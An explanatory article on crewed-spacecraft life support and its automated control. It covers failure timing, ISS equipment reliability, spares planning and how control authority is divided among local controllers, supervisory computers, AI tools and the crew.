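# AI and automated control of life support on crewed spacecraft: reliability, authority and safeguards

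## Life support on a crewed spacecraft and what controls it

A spacecraft's crew lives in a sealed cabin surrounded by vacuum, and their breathing uses up oxygen and adds carbon dioxide to the air. The environmental control and life support system (ECLSS) supplies oxygen and water, removes carbon dioxide, and maintains pressure, temperature and humidity. *International Space Station as a Testbed for Exploration Environmental Control and Life Support Systems* (Ridley, Brown et al., 2025) identifies it as a particularly challenging part of any mission beyond low Earth orbit. Computers run most of it because it has to work continuously, including while the crew sleeps. Designers have long had to decide how much authority one computer or program should have over this equipment, and AI models are now candidates for that role.

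### What the crew needs each day

For planning purposes, an astronaut breathes in about 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, breathes out about 1 kg of carbon dioxide, and needs about 2.5 to 4 kg of water for drinking, food and basic washing. These are rounded averages, and hard exercise raises them. Paul Boehm, who managed life support for NASA's Moon capsule, Orion, said in the NASA podcast interview *Life Support Systems* (2026) that the carbon dioxide load depends mainly on the number of crew members and their metabolic rates. He said valves and fluids are fairly easy to design for, but people are harder because they vary.

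Multiplying the daily figures by crew and mission length shows why long missions need different equipment from short ones.

| | One person, one day | Four people, 10 days | Four people, 900 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen consumed | 0.84 kg | 34 kg | 3 tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide produced | 1 kg | 40 kg | 3.6 tonnes |
| Water used | 2.5–4 kg | 100–160 kg | 9–14 tonnes |

A capsule can carry the ten-day supply, as Orion does with the oxygen and water in its European-built service module, according to NASA's (2026) report of a talk by the Orion vehicle manager, Branelle Rodriguez. To remove carbon dioxide, Orion uses a chemical called an amine, which absorbs the gas together with water vapour. The system then exposes the amine to the vacuum of space, which draws both out so that the amine can be reused.

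A long Mars mission would consume roughly 900 days of supplies, so recycling is preferable to launching them all. Space agencies have learned how to recycle on the International Space Station (ISS). *Designing For Human Presence in Space* (Wieland, 2005) lists the equipment in the station's American segment. Beds of desiccant dry the cabin air, then beds of zeolite, a mineral, trap its carbon dioxide. An oxygen generator splits water with electricity. Heat exchangers cool the air and remove moisture, charcoal and a catalytic oxidiser remove trace contaminants, and an analyser monitors six gases, including oxygen and carbon dioxide. Wieland also listed a planned test of a Sabatier reactor, which combines carbon dioxide with hydrogen to make water and methane. The station later ran one for several years.

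The Sabatier reactor connects the loops by combining carbon dioxide with hydrogen left over from oxygen generation to make methane and water: CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O. To make one person's daily 0.84 kg of oxygen, the generator splits about 0.95 kg of water, leaving about 0.11 kg of hydrogen. With perfect conversion, that hydrogen turns about 0.58 kg of carbon dioxide into 0.21 kg of methane and 0.47 kg of water, which is about half the water used to make the oxygen. The remaining 0.4 kg or so of the day's carbon dioxide has no hydrogen to react with, so it is vented overboard with the methane.

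In a system like this, a fault in one unit can affect others. If the oxygen generator stops, the Sabatier reactor runs out of hydrogen and stops making water. If a heat exchanger stops condensing moisture, the cabin becomes damp and the water processor loses part of its feed. Tanks between the units delay the spread of a fault, sometimes by days. The system also depends on ventilation, because warm breath does not rise in weightlessness. With the fans off, exhaled carbon dioxide can gather around a sleeping astronaut's head while a sensor across the cabin reads normal.

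### Three ways to control a cabin's temperature

A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and commands valves, pumps, heaters or fans. On Mercury, the first American crewed spacecraft, the astronaut did much of this himself. Wieland records that the pilot regulated suit and cabin temperature by adjusting a needle valve in the water line. On the Space Shuttle, a fan pushed cabin air towards a cold heat exchanger, and the system controlled the temperature by varying how much air bypassed the exchanger. The station's cooling units work similarly. The value a controller is meant to hold is called the set point, such as 22 °C if the crew wants the cabin at that temperature.

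The simplest controller works like a household thermostat. It sends all the air through the cold exchanger when the cabin reaches 23 °C and around it when the cabin falls to 21 °C. This design is cheap and easy to verify, but the cabin temperature keeps rising and falling, and condensation starts and stops with the cooling.

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller moves the bypass valve by degrees. It computes the error *e*, here the cabin temperature minus the set point, and sets the cooling by

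*cooling = K₁ × e + K₂ × (the sum of e over time) + K₃ × (the rate at which e is changing)*

Suppose two astronauts start exercising and the cabin warms to 23 °C. The controller's first term adds cooling in proportion to the error. On its own, it would leave the cabin above its target temperature, perhaps at 22.4 °C, because the cooling weakens as the error shrinks while the astronauts keep giving off extra heat. The second term grows as long as any error remains, which brings the cabin back to the target. The third responds to how fast the temperature is changing and reduces overshoot. Engineers tune the constants for all three terms. Jones (2019) explains in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* that this tuning determines how the loop responds to a disturbance and whether it is stable.

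Both controllers rely entirely on a sensor for information about the cabin. If the thermometer sticks at 25 °C, a PID loop that is working correctly will keep chilling the crew for as long as it has power, because the reading stays above the setpoint.

Supervisory control adds a higher-level computer that changes the set points and modes of the local controllers. It might lower the set point to 21 °C half an hour before scheduled exercise, or raise it to 24 °C when electrical power runs short. The local loop still moves the valve. If the supervisor stops sending commands, the cabin stays at the last set point, which is usually tolerable. If it sends a set point of 35 °C, a local controller without limits of its own will bring the cabin to 35 °C. Jones notes that a central computer may also take over the functions of the lower controllers altogether. Losing that computer is then more serious,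 because no lower controller remains to hold the temperature.

### Who controls what on the space station

Each recycling unit on the station has its own controller, close to the hardware. Jones calls this level of control "necessary and taken for granted". The controller handles the fixed sequences (such as closing a valve, heating a bed and opening a vent), on-off switching and continuous regulation that the unit needs.

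The American segment has three tiers of computers above the units. The lowest tier reads sensors and drives equipment in particular modules. The middle tier runs the software for whole systems, including life support and internal cooling. The top tier takes commands from the crew's laptops and from the ground, passes them down, and raises station-wide alarms. Some responses are automatic. For instance, when a fire alarm is triggered, the software shuts off ventilation between modules, because moving air feeds a fire and spreads smoke. The Russian segment has its own computers and life-support equipment.

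Jones reports that NASA originally expected the station to have supervisory control of the whole life-support system, but gave that up after finding it infeasible during design in the early 1990s. The computers in the tiers relay commands, check limits and switch modes, but do not continuously trade off oxygen, water and carbon dioxide processing against one another.

People on the ground fill much of that gap. Flight controllers in Houston monitor the life-support data day and night and send many of the routine commands, with support from specialist engineers. When a pump draws an odd current, the ground team usually notices the trend, compares it with past failures and works out a test. The astronauts replace parts and check connections. The 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system required automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), meaning that the system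 would detect a fault, find the failed part and restore the function on its own. According to Jones, NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement.

Jones also reports that operational problems with the equipment in orbit led NASA to put subsystem reliability and ease of repair ahead of system-level automation. This is a fair argument against expecting too much from automated control, as supervisory software cannot make up for a broken pump. But the argument is weaker for a crew that cannot easily reach a ground team.

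### Orion's first crewed flight

Artemis II was the first chance to see how this division of work carries over to the Moon. Four astronauts flew Orion around the Moon and back between 1 and 10 April 2026. The capsule's previous flight, in 2022, carried no crew and no life-support system, according to *Smooth Sailing for Artemis Crew So Far* (2026).

The reported results are good but limited. Boehm reported "great experience" with the amine system's control of carbon dioxide, and Rodriguez told InnovationMap that the flight had successfully demonstrated life support. In October NASA added that the cabin had stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit, about 24 °C, during the return to Earth. However, Boehm and Rodriguez managed the hardware they were assessing, and neither gave carbon dioxide readings. The ten-day flight also used stored supplies, so it did not test a recycling loop.

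In the best-known fault, wastewater did not vent properly, and the toilet was at times unusable because its storage tank had filled up (Strickland, Wattles and Prisco, 2026, *5 takeaways from NASA's biggest test in decades*). The mission's commander, Reid Wiseman, blamed a clogged vent line and defended the toilet itself (WLRN, 2026, *Artemis II crew reflects on historic moon mission after returning to Earth*). In its first assessment after the flight, NASA (2026) said engineers were looking for the root cause so that they could correct it before Artemis III. Wiseman also mentioned a pressure leak through what he called the "PCA assembly" (presumably the pressure control assembly), according to *Artemis II in retrospect*, an account of a crew discussion by Starlust, a minor outlet.

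About 15 minutes before the engine burn that would send Orion to the Moon, the crew received a false warning of a suspected cabin leak. *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports that the pilot, Victor Glover, later said the warning could have changed everything if it had come five minutes later. On the way home, a smoke detector went off about 80,000 miles (130,000 km) from Earth, and the crew had a tense few minutes before Mission Control stepped in, according to Starlust.

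More than 300 people supported the Artemis II flight from the Mission Evaluation Room in Houston, where they monitored the spacecraft's systems and were ready to respond in real time. Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2 to Take the Next Giant Leap* describes a flight control rehearsal in which a computer listed every reading that differed from what the flight plan predicted, and teams discussed the list before reporting to the flight director. During the flight, Orion's computers did most of the flying, while the astronauts took turns practising manual control.

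### What distance takes away

Dobrijevic gives Orion's greatest distance from Earth as 406,771 km. A radio signal covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds at the Moon's average distance. This delay makes conversation awkward but still possible. The crew had no contact with Earth during a planned blackout of about 40 minutes behind the Moon.

A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Suppose a cabin starts losing pressure when the delay is 20 minutes. If flight controllers in Houston take 10 minutes to agree on a remedy after the first data arrive, their command reaches the spacecraft 50 minutes after the leak began, and they wait another 20 minutes to learn whether it worked. Engineers call the interval between a failure and its harm to the crew or vehicle the time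 to effect. In this example, if a failure's time to effect is shorter than 50 minutes, the crew or onboard systems must handle it without help from Earth.

Communication delay also makes slower faults harder to diagnose from Earth. Diagnosis usually takes a series of small experiments, such as closing a valve, checking the pressure and deciding what to try next. If each step needs a 40-minute round trip, ten steps take close to seven hours, not counting the time spent on decisions. Roughly every two years, the Sun also comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts the radio link for about two weeks.

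A distant ground team can still study slow trends, rehearse repairs on a duplicate unit, write procedures and send new software, but it cannot control a fast process in real time or talk a crew through an emergency. A Mars craft must handle both with its own equipment, software and crew of about four, who could not match the expertise of 300 specialists. This is the main argument for more autonomy on board, whether or not that autonomy involves AI.

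### Human rating

Any spacecraft that NASA develops to carry people must pass through human rating, the agency's process for certifying that a space system is acceptably safe for them. NPR 8705.2, *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems*, sets out the process and the evidence a programme must present. NASA-STD-8719.29, *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating*, contains the technical requirements, including those on tolerating failures and on the crew's ability to override automation. A companion standard, NASA-STD-3001, covers crew health and sets limits for cabin air, among other things. Besides keeping the chance of an accident low, the design must meet the needs of the people aboard, make use of their abilities, and give them a way to survive hazards that the controls fail to contain. For example, Boehm's team designed Orion and its suits to keep the crew alive for up to six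 days if the cabin loses pressure on the way to the Moon.

### What AI does aboard in 2026

Crewed spacecraft currently use AI for monitoring, advice and assistance. CIMON, a floating ball with a screen, built by Airbus and IBM for the German space agency, first flew to the ISS in 2018 to answer astronauts' spoken questions and show them procedures. In 2025 Booz Allen Hamilton, an American contractor, put a version of Meta's Llama language model on a computer aboard the station, and the crew of China's Tiangong station began using Wukong AI, a language-model assistant for questions and planning. On the ground, NASA's Inductive Monitoring System has learned the normal range of readings from archived station data and alerts flight controllers when readings deviate from it.

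Conventional controllers, running logic that engineers wrote and tested, manage the oxygen supply, cabin pressure and carbon dioxide removal on crewed spacecraft. No space agency or company has announced giving command of any of these to a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. An unannounced experiment is possible, but it would be surprising.

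Jones found that many attempts to apply AI to space life support, over decades of research, had produced no significant improvement in its control. He expected any future use to come from general progress in AI rather than from NASA's own life-support research. One of his reasons, which is relevant to any system that learns from data, is that the ISS has had only one working life-support system, in a place that is hard to reach, whereas carmakers have developed advanced controls over many generations of models and tens of millions of vehicles.

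## Finding which failures threaten the crew, how soon and how often

Before choosing a controller for this equipment, a designer has to know which failures would hurt the crew and how quickly. This largely determines which responses must be automatic and which can wait for an astronaut or for Houston. How often the equipment breaks is a separate question, and engineers have both badly overestimated and badly underestimated it on the space station.

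### Loss and malfunction

The usual first step is a functional failure modes and effects analysis (FFMEA). *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) describes how designers of NASA's crewed craft should do one. The designers list every function that the onboard computers must carry out. For each function, they record the worst that could happen to the crew and the mission if it stops (loss), or if the computers perform it wrongly, at the wrong time or without being commanded to (malfunction). They also record the mission phase and how long the failure would take to have its effect. In one sample entry, a malfunction of attitude control during docking causes a collision that kills the crew in under a minute.

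The analysis leaves out how likely each failure is, so that no one dismisses a failure as improbable without working out what it would do. It also gives no credit for backups or protective devices, because designers do it before they settle on an architecture. Hodson and colleagues warn that designers sometimes consider only loss of a function and overlook inadvertent activation and other dangerous failures that have happened in practice.

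The entries for four life-support functions might look like this on an imaginary Mars craft cruising with four people in a 100-cubic-metre cabin. The times are rough estimates.

| Function | Failure | Worst effect | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal | Loss | The gas builds up, causing headaches and poor judgement, then unconsciousness | About 1.5 hours to NASA's limit, most of a day to an emergency |
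| | Malfunction | Valves connect the cabin to the vacuum line that cleans the beds, and air escapes | About 6 minutes to 70 kPa through a 25 mm opening |
| Oxygen supply | Loss | Oxygen runs down slowly as the crew breathes it | About 2 days for its pressure to fall from 21 to 16 kPa |
| | Malfunction | A valve sticks open and the cabin becomes a fire hazard, or hydrogen mixes with oxygen inside the generator and ignites | Minutes to hours for the valve, possibly seconds for the hydrogen |
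| Pressure relief | Loss | If a gas supply also sticks open, pressure rises until it damages the hull | Hours, depending on the gas flow |
| | Malfunction | The relief valve opens when it should not, and air escapes | Minutes to hours, depending on the valve's size |
| Ventilation | Loss | Exhaled carbon dioxide collects around a sleeping astronaut, and smoke may not reach a detector | Under an hour |
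| | Malfunction | Fans keep running during a fire and spread the smoke | Minutes |

The two entries for carbon dioxide removal show why the loss of a function alone is a poor guide to the danger. If the unit stops, the crew has hours to repair it or switch to something else. If its valves open a path to space, the crew may have minutes, and a second carbon dioxide remover would not help because the craft needs a way to close the path.

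Hodson and colleagues also want designers to consider failures in combination, since two functions that are not very critical on their own can be critical together. A relief valve jammed shut does no harm while the pressure is normal. An oxygen valve jammed open raises the risk of fire, but a working relief valve at least limits the pressure. If both valves jam in these positions, the rising pressure endangers the hull.

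Sometimes one fault disables two systems. *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the station's Node 3 module, where the carbon dioxide remover draws its air from a single cabin cooling unit. If the cooling unit fails, flight controllers also have to shut down the carbon dioxide remover. The American laboratory module has two cooling units, so if one fails, the crew or the ground can switch to the other by moving an air valve. Designers need to find such links early, because a backup is of little use if the same fault disables it.

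### How fast carbon dioxide builds up

The partial pressure of a gas is the part of the cabin's total pressure that comes from that gas. Spacecraft engineers often give it in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), with ordinary sea-level air at 760 mmHg, or 101 kPa. Four people who each breathe out 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day produce about 3.8 moles of it an hour. At 22 °C in a 100-cubic-metre cabin, the ideal gas law gives

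*pressure rise = nRT / V = 3.8 × 8.314 × 295 / 100 ≈ 93 pascals an hour*

or about 0.7 mmHg an hour. In 20 cubic metres, roughly Orion's pressurised volume, the rise is five times as fast, at 3.5 mmHg an hour.

NASA's crew-health standard, NASA-STD-3001, limits the average over an hour to 3 mmHg. The agency's emergency limit for a single hour of exposure is much higher, at about 15 mmHg. Suppose the cabin is at 2 mmHg when removal stops:

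| Cabin | Rise per hour | Time to 3 mmHg | Time to 15 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people, 20 m³ | 3.5 mmHg | 17 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| 4 people, 100 m³ | 0.7 mmHg | 1.4 hours | 19 hours |
| 7 people, 1,000 m³ (about the size of the ISS) | 0.12 mmHg | 8 hours | 4 days |

Carbon dioxide above 3 mmHg is a reason to act, but nobody collapses at that level. Even in the small cabin, an awake crew has time to start a backup. Chen and colleagues note that on the station this could be a bed of lithium hydroxide, which absorbs the gas chemically, with a portable fan to push air through it. This works only for a short time because the chemical runs out.

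All of this assumes that fans mix the air. If they stop and a sleeper's breath stays within one cubic metre, carbon dioxide there rises by about 17 mmHg an hour at the average daily rate of exhalation, and reaches 15 mmHg in about 45 minutes. It would probably take longer, because a sleeping person exhales less carbon dioxide than the average and some air always drifts. A sensor elsewhere in the cabin would miss the build-up, so ventilation needs its own alarm, based on fan speed or airflow.

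### How fast a cabin leaks

When air escapes through a hole into vacuum, it reaches the speed of sound in the hole and can go no faster. Engineers call this choked flow. The mass escaping each second is then proportional to the pressure remaining in the cabin, so the pressure *P* falls exponentially from its starting value *P₀*:

*P = P₀ × e^(−t/τ), where τ = V / (0.58 × A × c)*

Here *V* is the cabin volume, *A* the area of the hole, *c* the speed of sound in the cabin air (about 344 metres a second), and 0.58 a constant for air. A hole 6 mm across has an area of 0.000028 square metres. For a 100-cubic-metre cabin, τ comes to about 4.9 hours, and the time to fall from 101 to 70 kPa is

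*t = τ × ln(101/70) = 4.9 × 0.37 ≈ 1.8 hours*

At 70 kPa the crew would be breathing air like that at 3,000 metres above sea level. They would be uncomfortable but could still work. The calculation assumes constant temperature, no gas added from the tanks and a smooth hole. A ragged hole would let less air through, which might extend the time to a little over two hours.

The crew would have warning well before then. Chen and colleagues put the station's normal pressure band at 724 to 770 mmHg, and the leaking cabin would drop below that band in about 13 minutes. Doubling the hole's diameter would cut the 1.8 hours to 27 minutes, and the original 6 mm hole in a 20-cubic-metre capsule would cut it to 22 minutes. If Houston's first useful command arrives 50 minutes after the leak begins, as it could near Mars, the larger cabin with the 6 mm hole will have fallen to 85 kPa and the capsule to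 43 kPa, about the air pressure at an altitude of 6,700 metres.

Most real leaks on the station have been far slower, which gives people time to study them and to disagree. A Russian module has leaked for years. According to Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026), NASA ordered five astronauts on 5 June 2026 to board their docked Crew Dragon capsule and prepare for an emergency departure. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter*, NASA feared that a procedure in the leaking area could put the structure there at greater risk. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, decided to take more measurements instead, and the five returned to normal work. A leak's time to effect can therefore shorten while people are working on it, and NASA moved the crew before it knew whether that would happen.

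### Which failures leave time for a person

Hodson and colleagues base a spacecraft's response to a failure on the time to effect. When that time is short, the craft must rely on onboard autonomy, and often on redundant parts that keep a failed part from affecting the rest. When it is long, the computers can detect the failure and leave the response to people.

An astronaut might need ten minutes to wake up, read an alarm, float to another module and find the right valve. On that assumption, several failures in the analysis require automatic action. The craft must close a valve that is venting the cabin, stop the fans when it detects a fire, and relieve excess pressure, which a spring-loaded valve can do without a computer. According to Chen and colleagues, the controller on the station's oxygen generator also shuts the generator down if sensors detect traces of hydrogen in the oxygen.

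In the 100-cubic-metre cabin, the crew has about two days to respond if the oxygen supply fails and most of a day if carbon dioxide removal fails. A person can handle either failure in that time, provided an alarm has sounded. If the water supply fails, a full tank gives the crew days more. In a capsule, losing the same carbon dioxide remover leaves so little time that an automatic switch to a backup starts to look sensible, especially while the crew sleeps. The right amount of automation therefore depends on the size of the cabin as well as on the machine.

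An automatic response can itself be lost or malfunction. A system that closes the hatches between modules when it detects a leak could close them on a false reading and trap someone on the wrong side. Hodson and colleagues therefore ask designers to show what prevents automatic recovery from starting by mistake. When people have time to check, letting them do so is usually safer than automating the response.

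### How often the equipment has broken

The functional analysis does not include how likely each failure is, but the designer must consider this when deciding what to carry and what to duplicate. The best evidence comes from the station, where crews have lived with recycling equipment for many years.

NASA activated the International Space Station's American oxygen generator in July 2007. It had run for a total of about 240 days when high voltage in its electrolysis cells caused it to shut down in July 2010, according to an incident record from the Clean Hydrogen Partnership, a European research body. *On Orbit ISS Oxygen Generation System Operation Status* reports that acid had been accumulating in the generator's water loop and filters had been clogging. The hydrogen sensors' readings also drifted apart, and a new spare pump failed to start. The generator ran continuously only after May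 2011, when it was fitted with a resin bed to clean the water loop.

The oxygen generator's later record is better, though it still needed repeated repairs. Takada, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Status of the Advanced Oxygen Generation Assembly* that it had made 14.6 tonnes of oxygen by the end of April 2025, enough to supply one person for almost 48 years at 0.84 kg a day. The cell stack, which splits the water, kept wearing out, and crews replaced it in 2016, 2021 and 2024, after about six, five and three years of service. The engineers suspect that the stack replaced in 2024 aged faster because a larger crew needed more oxygen. Several pumps also locked up when a nickel coating shed deposits onto their gears.

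Carbon dioxide removal has had a similar mix of problems. For 2023 alone, *ISS ECLS System Overview of Events 2023* (Robinson, Balistreri and colleagues, 2024) lists issues with the absorbent beds, a heater controller, a blower and the selector valves, which route gas through the beds.

*International Space Station Operational Experience and its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability* (Owens and de Weck, 2018) examines whether this is worse than NASA expected by comparing the original failure-rate estimates for 50 replaceable life-support units with those in NASA's database in February 2018. NASA had updated the database estimates using a Bayesian method, in which an early failure raises the estimate, and a late failure or a long period of operation without failure lowers it.

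Of the 50 units, 25 now looked more reliable than predicted, and 13 of those had a failure rate less than half the original estimate. Nine looked less reliable, and three of those were failing at more than four times the predicted rate, including the carbon dioxide selector valve, at 4.24 times. The other 16 estimates had not changed, mostly because the units had not run long enough to test the predictions.

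The worst case was a pump that moves urine into the station's distillation unit. It failed nine times after November 2008, each time before reaching its predicted mean life, and the first failure came at less than 12% of that life. NASA's estimate of its failure rate rose to 7.8 times the original. The unit that had most outperformed its prediction was the urine processor's electronic controller, which commands the pump. Its failure rate was only 0.22 times the estimate.

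These figures end in early 2018, so they do not reflect later redesigns. They suggest that designers should especially distrust predictions for new pumps and valves, and should plan for a few of those predictions to be wrong by a large factor, even though they cannot know which ones in advance.

### How many spares are enough

A crew that can repair its equipment needs the right part on board. If a part fails at random at a constant rate, the expected number of failures *m* is the length of the mission divided by the part's mean life. The probability that *n* spares will be enough is the sum of the Poisson probabilities for 0 to *n* failures:

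*P = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mⁿ/n!)*

Take a part with a mean life of 10,000 hours that runs continuously for three years, or 26,280 hours. It fails 2.6 times on average. Packing three spares looks reasonable and gives only a 73% chance of having enough:

| Spares carried | Chance that they are enough |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 94.9% |
| 6 | 98.2% |
| 7 | 99.4% |
| 9 | 99.96% |

Seven spares meet a 99% target for this one part, but the crew needs enough spares for every part on the craft. With twenty such parts and seven spares of each, the chance of having enough of everything is 0.994 to the twentieth power, or about 89%. Raising that to 99% takes nine spares of each part, or 180 in all.

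The calculation also depends on knowing the failure rate. If the part failed 4.24 times as often as predicted, as the selector valve did, the mission would have about 11 failures, and seven spares would be enough only 13% of the time. Owens and de Weck found the same effect across their 50 units. For a 30-day mission, spares planned from the original estimates to keep the chance of running short to 1 in 1,000 would actually have left a chance of about 1 in 200. Owens and de Weck also multiply each failure rate by a factor to account for spares used for reasons outside the part, such as crew error and false alarms, since a wrong diagnosis can use up a spare too.

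By one calculation, a 1,200-day Mars mission would need 9.7 tonnes of spares for the 50 kinds of unit to have a 99.5% chance of carrying enough. The equipment itself weighs about 1.4 tonnes. The original estimates of failure rates were less certain, so planners using them would have had to pack 14.3 tonnes of spares. Updating those estimates with years of breakdown data from the station cut the calculated mass by 4.6 tonnes.

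The station manages with far less because cargo ships keep arriving. Chen and colleagues say it carries one spare fan and one spare water separator for its cabin cooling units, but no spare heat exchanger, because heat exchangers are bulky and deteriorate slowly enough for NASA to launch a new one in time. A Mars crew could see the same slow deterioration but could not get a replacement.

Ground testing can reduce uncertainty about failure rates, but it is slow. Owens and de Weck (2019), in *How Much Testing is Needed to Manage Supportability Risks for Beyond-LEO Missions?*, calculate that showing a mean life of at least 10,000 hours with 80% confidence takes 16,094 hours (1.84 years) of testing without a failure. One failure during the test raises that to about 30,000 hours. Testing several copies at once accumulates the hours faster, but it may not reveal parts that wear out with age. If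 engineers fix a weakness that the test exposes, the new design may have its own weaknesses, so some of the uncertainty returns.

### When nobody is aboard

The spares calculations all assume that someone is aboard to install the spare. In one common plan for Mars, the crew leaves its ship empty in orbit while living on the surface, perhaps for 500 days. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) examines what the ship would have to do for itself during that time.

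Some failures become harmless when the crew is away, such as the loss of carbon dioxide removal. Badger and colleagues expect the water recovery system and the oxygen supply to be off. Shutting off the oxygen reduces the risk of fire. But the ship still has to keep pipes from freezing and moisture from condensing on equipment. Too much pressure could damage the hull, and too little could ruin systems that the crew needs for the journey home. Stagnant water may need circulation or a biocide. A failure analysis therefore has to record the mission phase, because a function that is vital in one phase can be irrelevant in the next.

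During the roughly two to three weeks when the Sun disrupts the link with Earth, the ship would have to manage without ground control. The crew on the surface might still reach it, but only when its orbit brought it into view. Badger and colleagues therefore want every system to allow several hours between the first sign of trouble and a critical effect, an interval they call time to criticality. They compared this with how life support runs today:

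| Task | Time between commands from people, now | Needed | Time to criticality, now | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning the air | Minutes | Days to months | Minutes (excess oxygen) to months | Hours to months |
| Managing pressure | Minutes | Weeks to months | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Managing water | Hours | Weeks to months | Minutes (leak) to weeks (quality) | Hours (leak) to months (quality) |
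| Monitoring the environment | Minutes | Days to months | Depends on the system | Hours to months |

The "needed" figures are partly expert judgement about what is feasible, but the gap in the first pair of columns is large. People now send some of these systems a command every few minutes, but on the empty ship those systems would have to run for days or months without one.

For example, a 100-cubic-metre cabin with a hole half a millimetre across would lose air so slowly that a crew would have days to find and patch it. With no crew aboard and no replacement gas, the pressure would fall to about 63 kPa in two weeks and 50 kPa in three. The ship would need to detect the leak and either add nitrogen or seal off the module with hatches and valves that don't have to be operated by hand. Badger and colleagues raise the possibility of using robots to carry sensors around the cabin and operate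 valves that have no motor. Robots could save the weight of fitting motors everywhere, but they could also break while nobody is aboard.

A breakdown presents the same difficulty. Suppose a pump with a 10,000-hour mean life must run throughout the 500 days. Its chance of surviving is about 30%, and spare pumps in storage do not improve it. With a second pump already plumbed in and software that switches to it, the chance that one is still running at the end rises to 66%. With three pumps it is 88%, and with four 97%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that idle pumps do not age, that the switch always works and that the pumps fail independently. Although the extra pumps also add weight, automation makes a large and measurable difference here.

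The ship must also bring its life support back into service before the crew returns, with nearly all of its systems running close to full operation for a time. That is a bad time to find that a valve seized months ago, so it makes sense for the ship to exercise such parts periodically while the crew is away.

### What automation can do for unreliable hardware

The oxygen generator's worn cell stack is a useful case for judging how much better control could have helped. Takada and colleagues report that in August 2024 engineers on the ground noticed one cell's voltage falling during standby. By 16 September it was 1.42 volts, against a normal 1.53. The generator's automatic shutdown limit was 1.0 volt, so its controller would not have shut it down at that point. The engineers feared that a hot spot would burn a pinhole in the cell's membrane and start a fire inside the unit. NASA shut the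 generator down that day, with 12 people aboard the station. The crew replaced the whole assembly two days later, and the generator was making oxygen again soon afterwards.

Software could have spotted that trend just by comparing each cell with its neighbours and its own past readings. On a Mars craft, the crew or an onboard system would have to do this. The engineers have recommended keeping the new stack's output below 60% when practical, to avoid dry spots in the membranes, and an automated scheduler could help by spreading production over the day. Takada and colleagues say only that the limit may help extend the stack's life. The old stack was worn out, and astronauts had to install a replacement unit to restore the oxygen supply.

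Automatic protection can also stop equipment that should have kept running. Four times in 2024, the generator shut itself down during start-up because too much water had collected in the part that separates hydrogen from water. Engineers traced this to trapped gas and a faulty pressure regulator, decided that the extra water was tolerable, and raised the limit from 10 to 15 cubic inches. After that, the shutdowns stopped. An onboard system that could do the same without Houston would have the authority to loosen its own safety limits, and a mistaken diagnosis could lead it to remove protection the crew needed.

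Jones cites a 2003 analysis he co-wrote, which concluded that basic low-level control is adequate for life support and that advanced control adds complexity without a clear gain in reliability. The record of the urine processor's controller suggests that extra electronics may not be the main danger, but it provides little evidence about the faults that complex software could introduce. But when a ship has no crew aboard and the Sun blocks contact with Earth, automatic recovery may be the only kind possible.

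When a crew is aboard and can make repairs, longer-lived parts bring a more certain benefit. Doubling the mean life of the twenty 10,000-hour parts would reduce the spares needed for a 99% chance of having enough of everything from nine of each part to six, or 60 fewer in total. A controller can help parts last longer by avoiding needless wear or by stopping the crew from replacing parts that still work.

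## Dividing control between local controllers, a supervisory computer and the crew

Once designers know which failures need an automatic response, they must choose which computer will respond and what else it can command. They can leave each unit to its own controller, add a supervisory computer above the local controllers, or have one central computer control every unit. For safety, these designs differ mainly in how much equipment a single wrong command can affect.

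### Three arrangements

Independent local controllers do not accept commands from other computers. Engineers can test each one separately, and a defect in the carbon dioxide remover's controller can directly affect only the remover's own valves, blower and heaters. Such a defect can still be dangerous, because some of those valves lead to vacuum, but it cannot also stop the oxygen generator.

The drawback of local controllers is that they don't coordinate the units with one another. If the cabin has plenty of oxygen, for example, the oxygen generator's controller cuts production. Less hydrogen then reaches the Sabatier reactor, which makes less water, while the carbon dioxide remover keeps delivering gas that the reactor cannot use. The ship loses water even though every controller is working correctly. *System Engineering and Integration of Controls for Advanced Life Support*, which describes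 a test rig for treating water with microbes, warns that risky interactions can appear among any set of interdependent autonomous controllers. On the space station, people on the ground do most of the coordination.

A layered hierarchy keeps the local controllers and adds supervisory control above them. *Online Hierarchical Fault-Adaptive Control for Advanced Life Support Systems* (2004) describes a design in which local units diagnose and adapt to faults, which keeps the models simple, while the upper level manages competing demands for shared resources. A wrong command from the supervisor can affect every unit, but only through settings that the local controllers accept. For example, if the oxygen controller rejects any set point outside 19 to 23 kPa, an order for 10 kPa has no effect. These limits do not stop a command that is normally acceptable but wrong at that moment, such as putting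 the carbon dioxide remover on standby while the crew exercises.

A central controller can replace the local ones. This design needs fewer computers, and because one program receives all the readings, it can respond directly to a combination of faults. But that program can also operate every valve, so a single defect could stop the fans, close the oxygen valve and open a vent within the same second, with no local controller to block the commands. Backup computers can take over from one that halts, but if they run the same program, they may repeat a wrong command.

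*Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System* (Aaseng, Frank and colleagues) describes a control hierarchy that NASA tested on the ground in 2018. A vehicle manager ran a largely simulated habitat, and a separate controller ran the habitat's power system. Every five minutes, the power controller sent the manager a two-hour forecast of the power and energy available. The manager sent back a schedule of which equipment would be on and the order in which to switch it off if power ran short. After a fault, the power controller disconnected equipment in that order without waiting for the manager, then reported what it had done.

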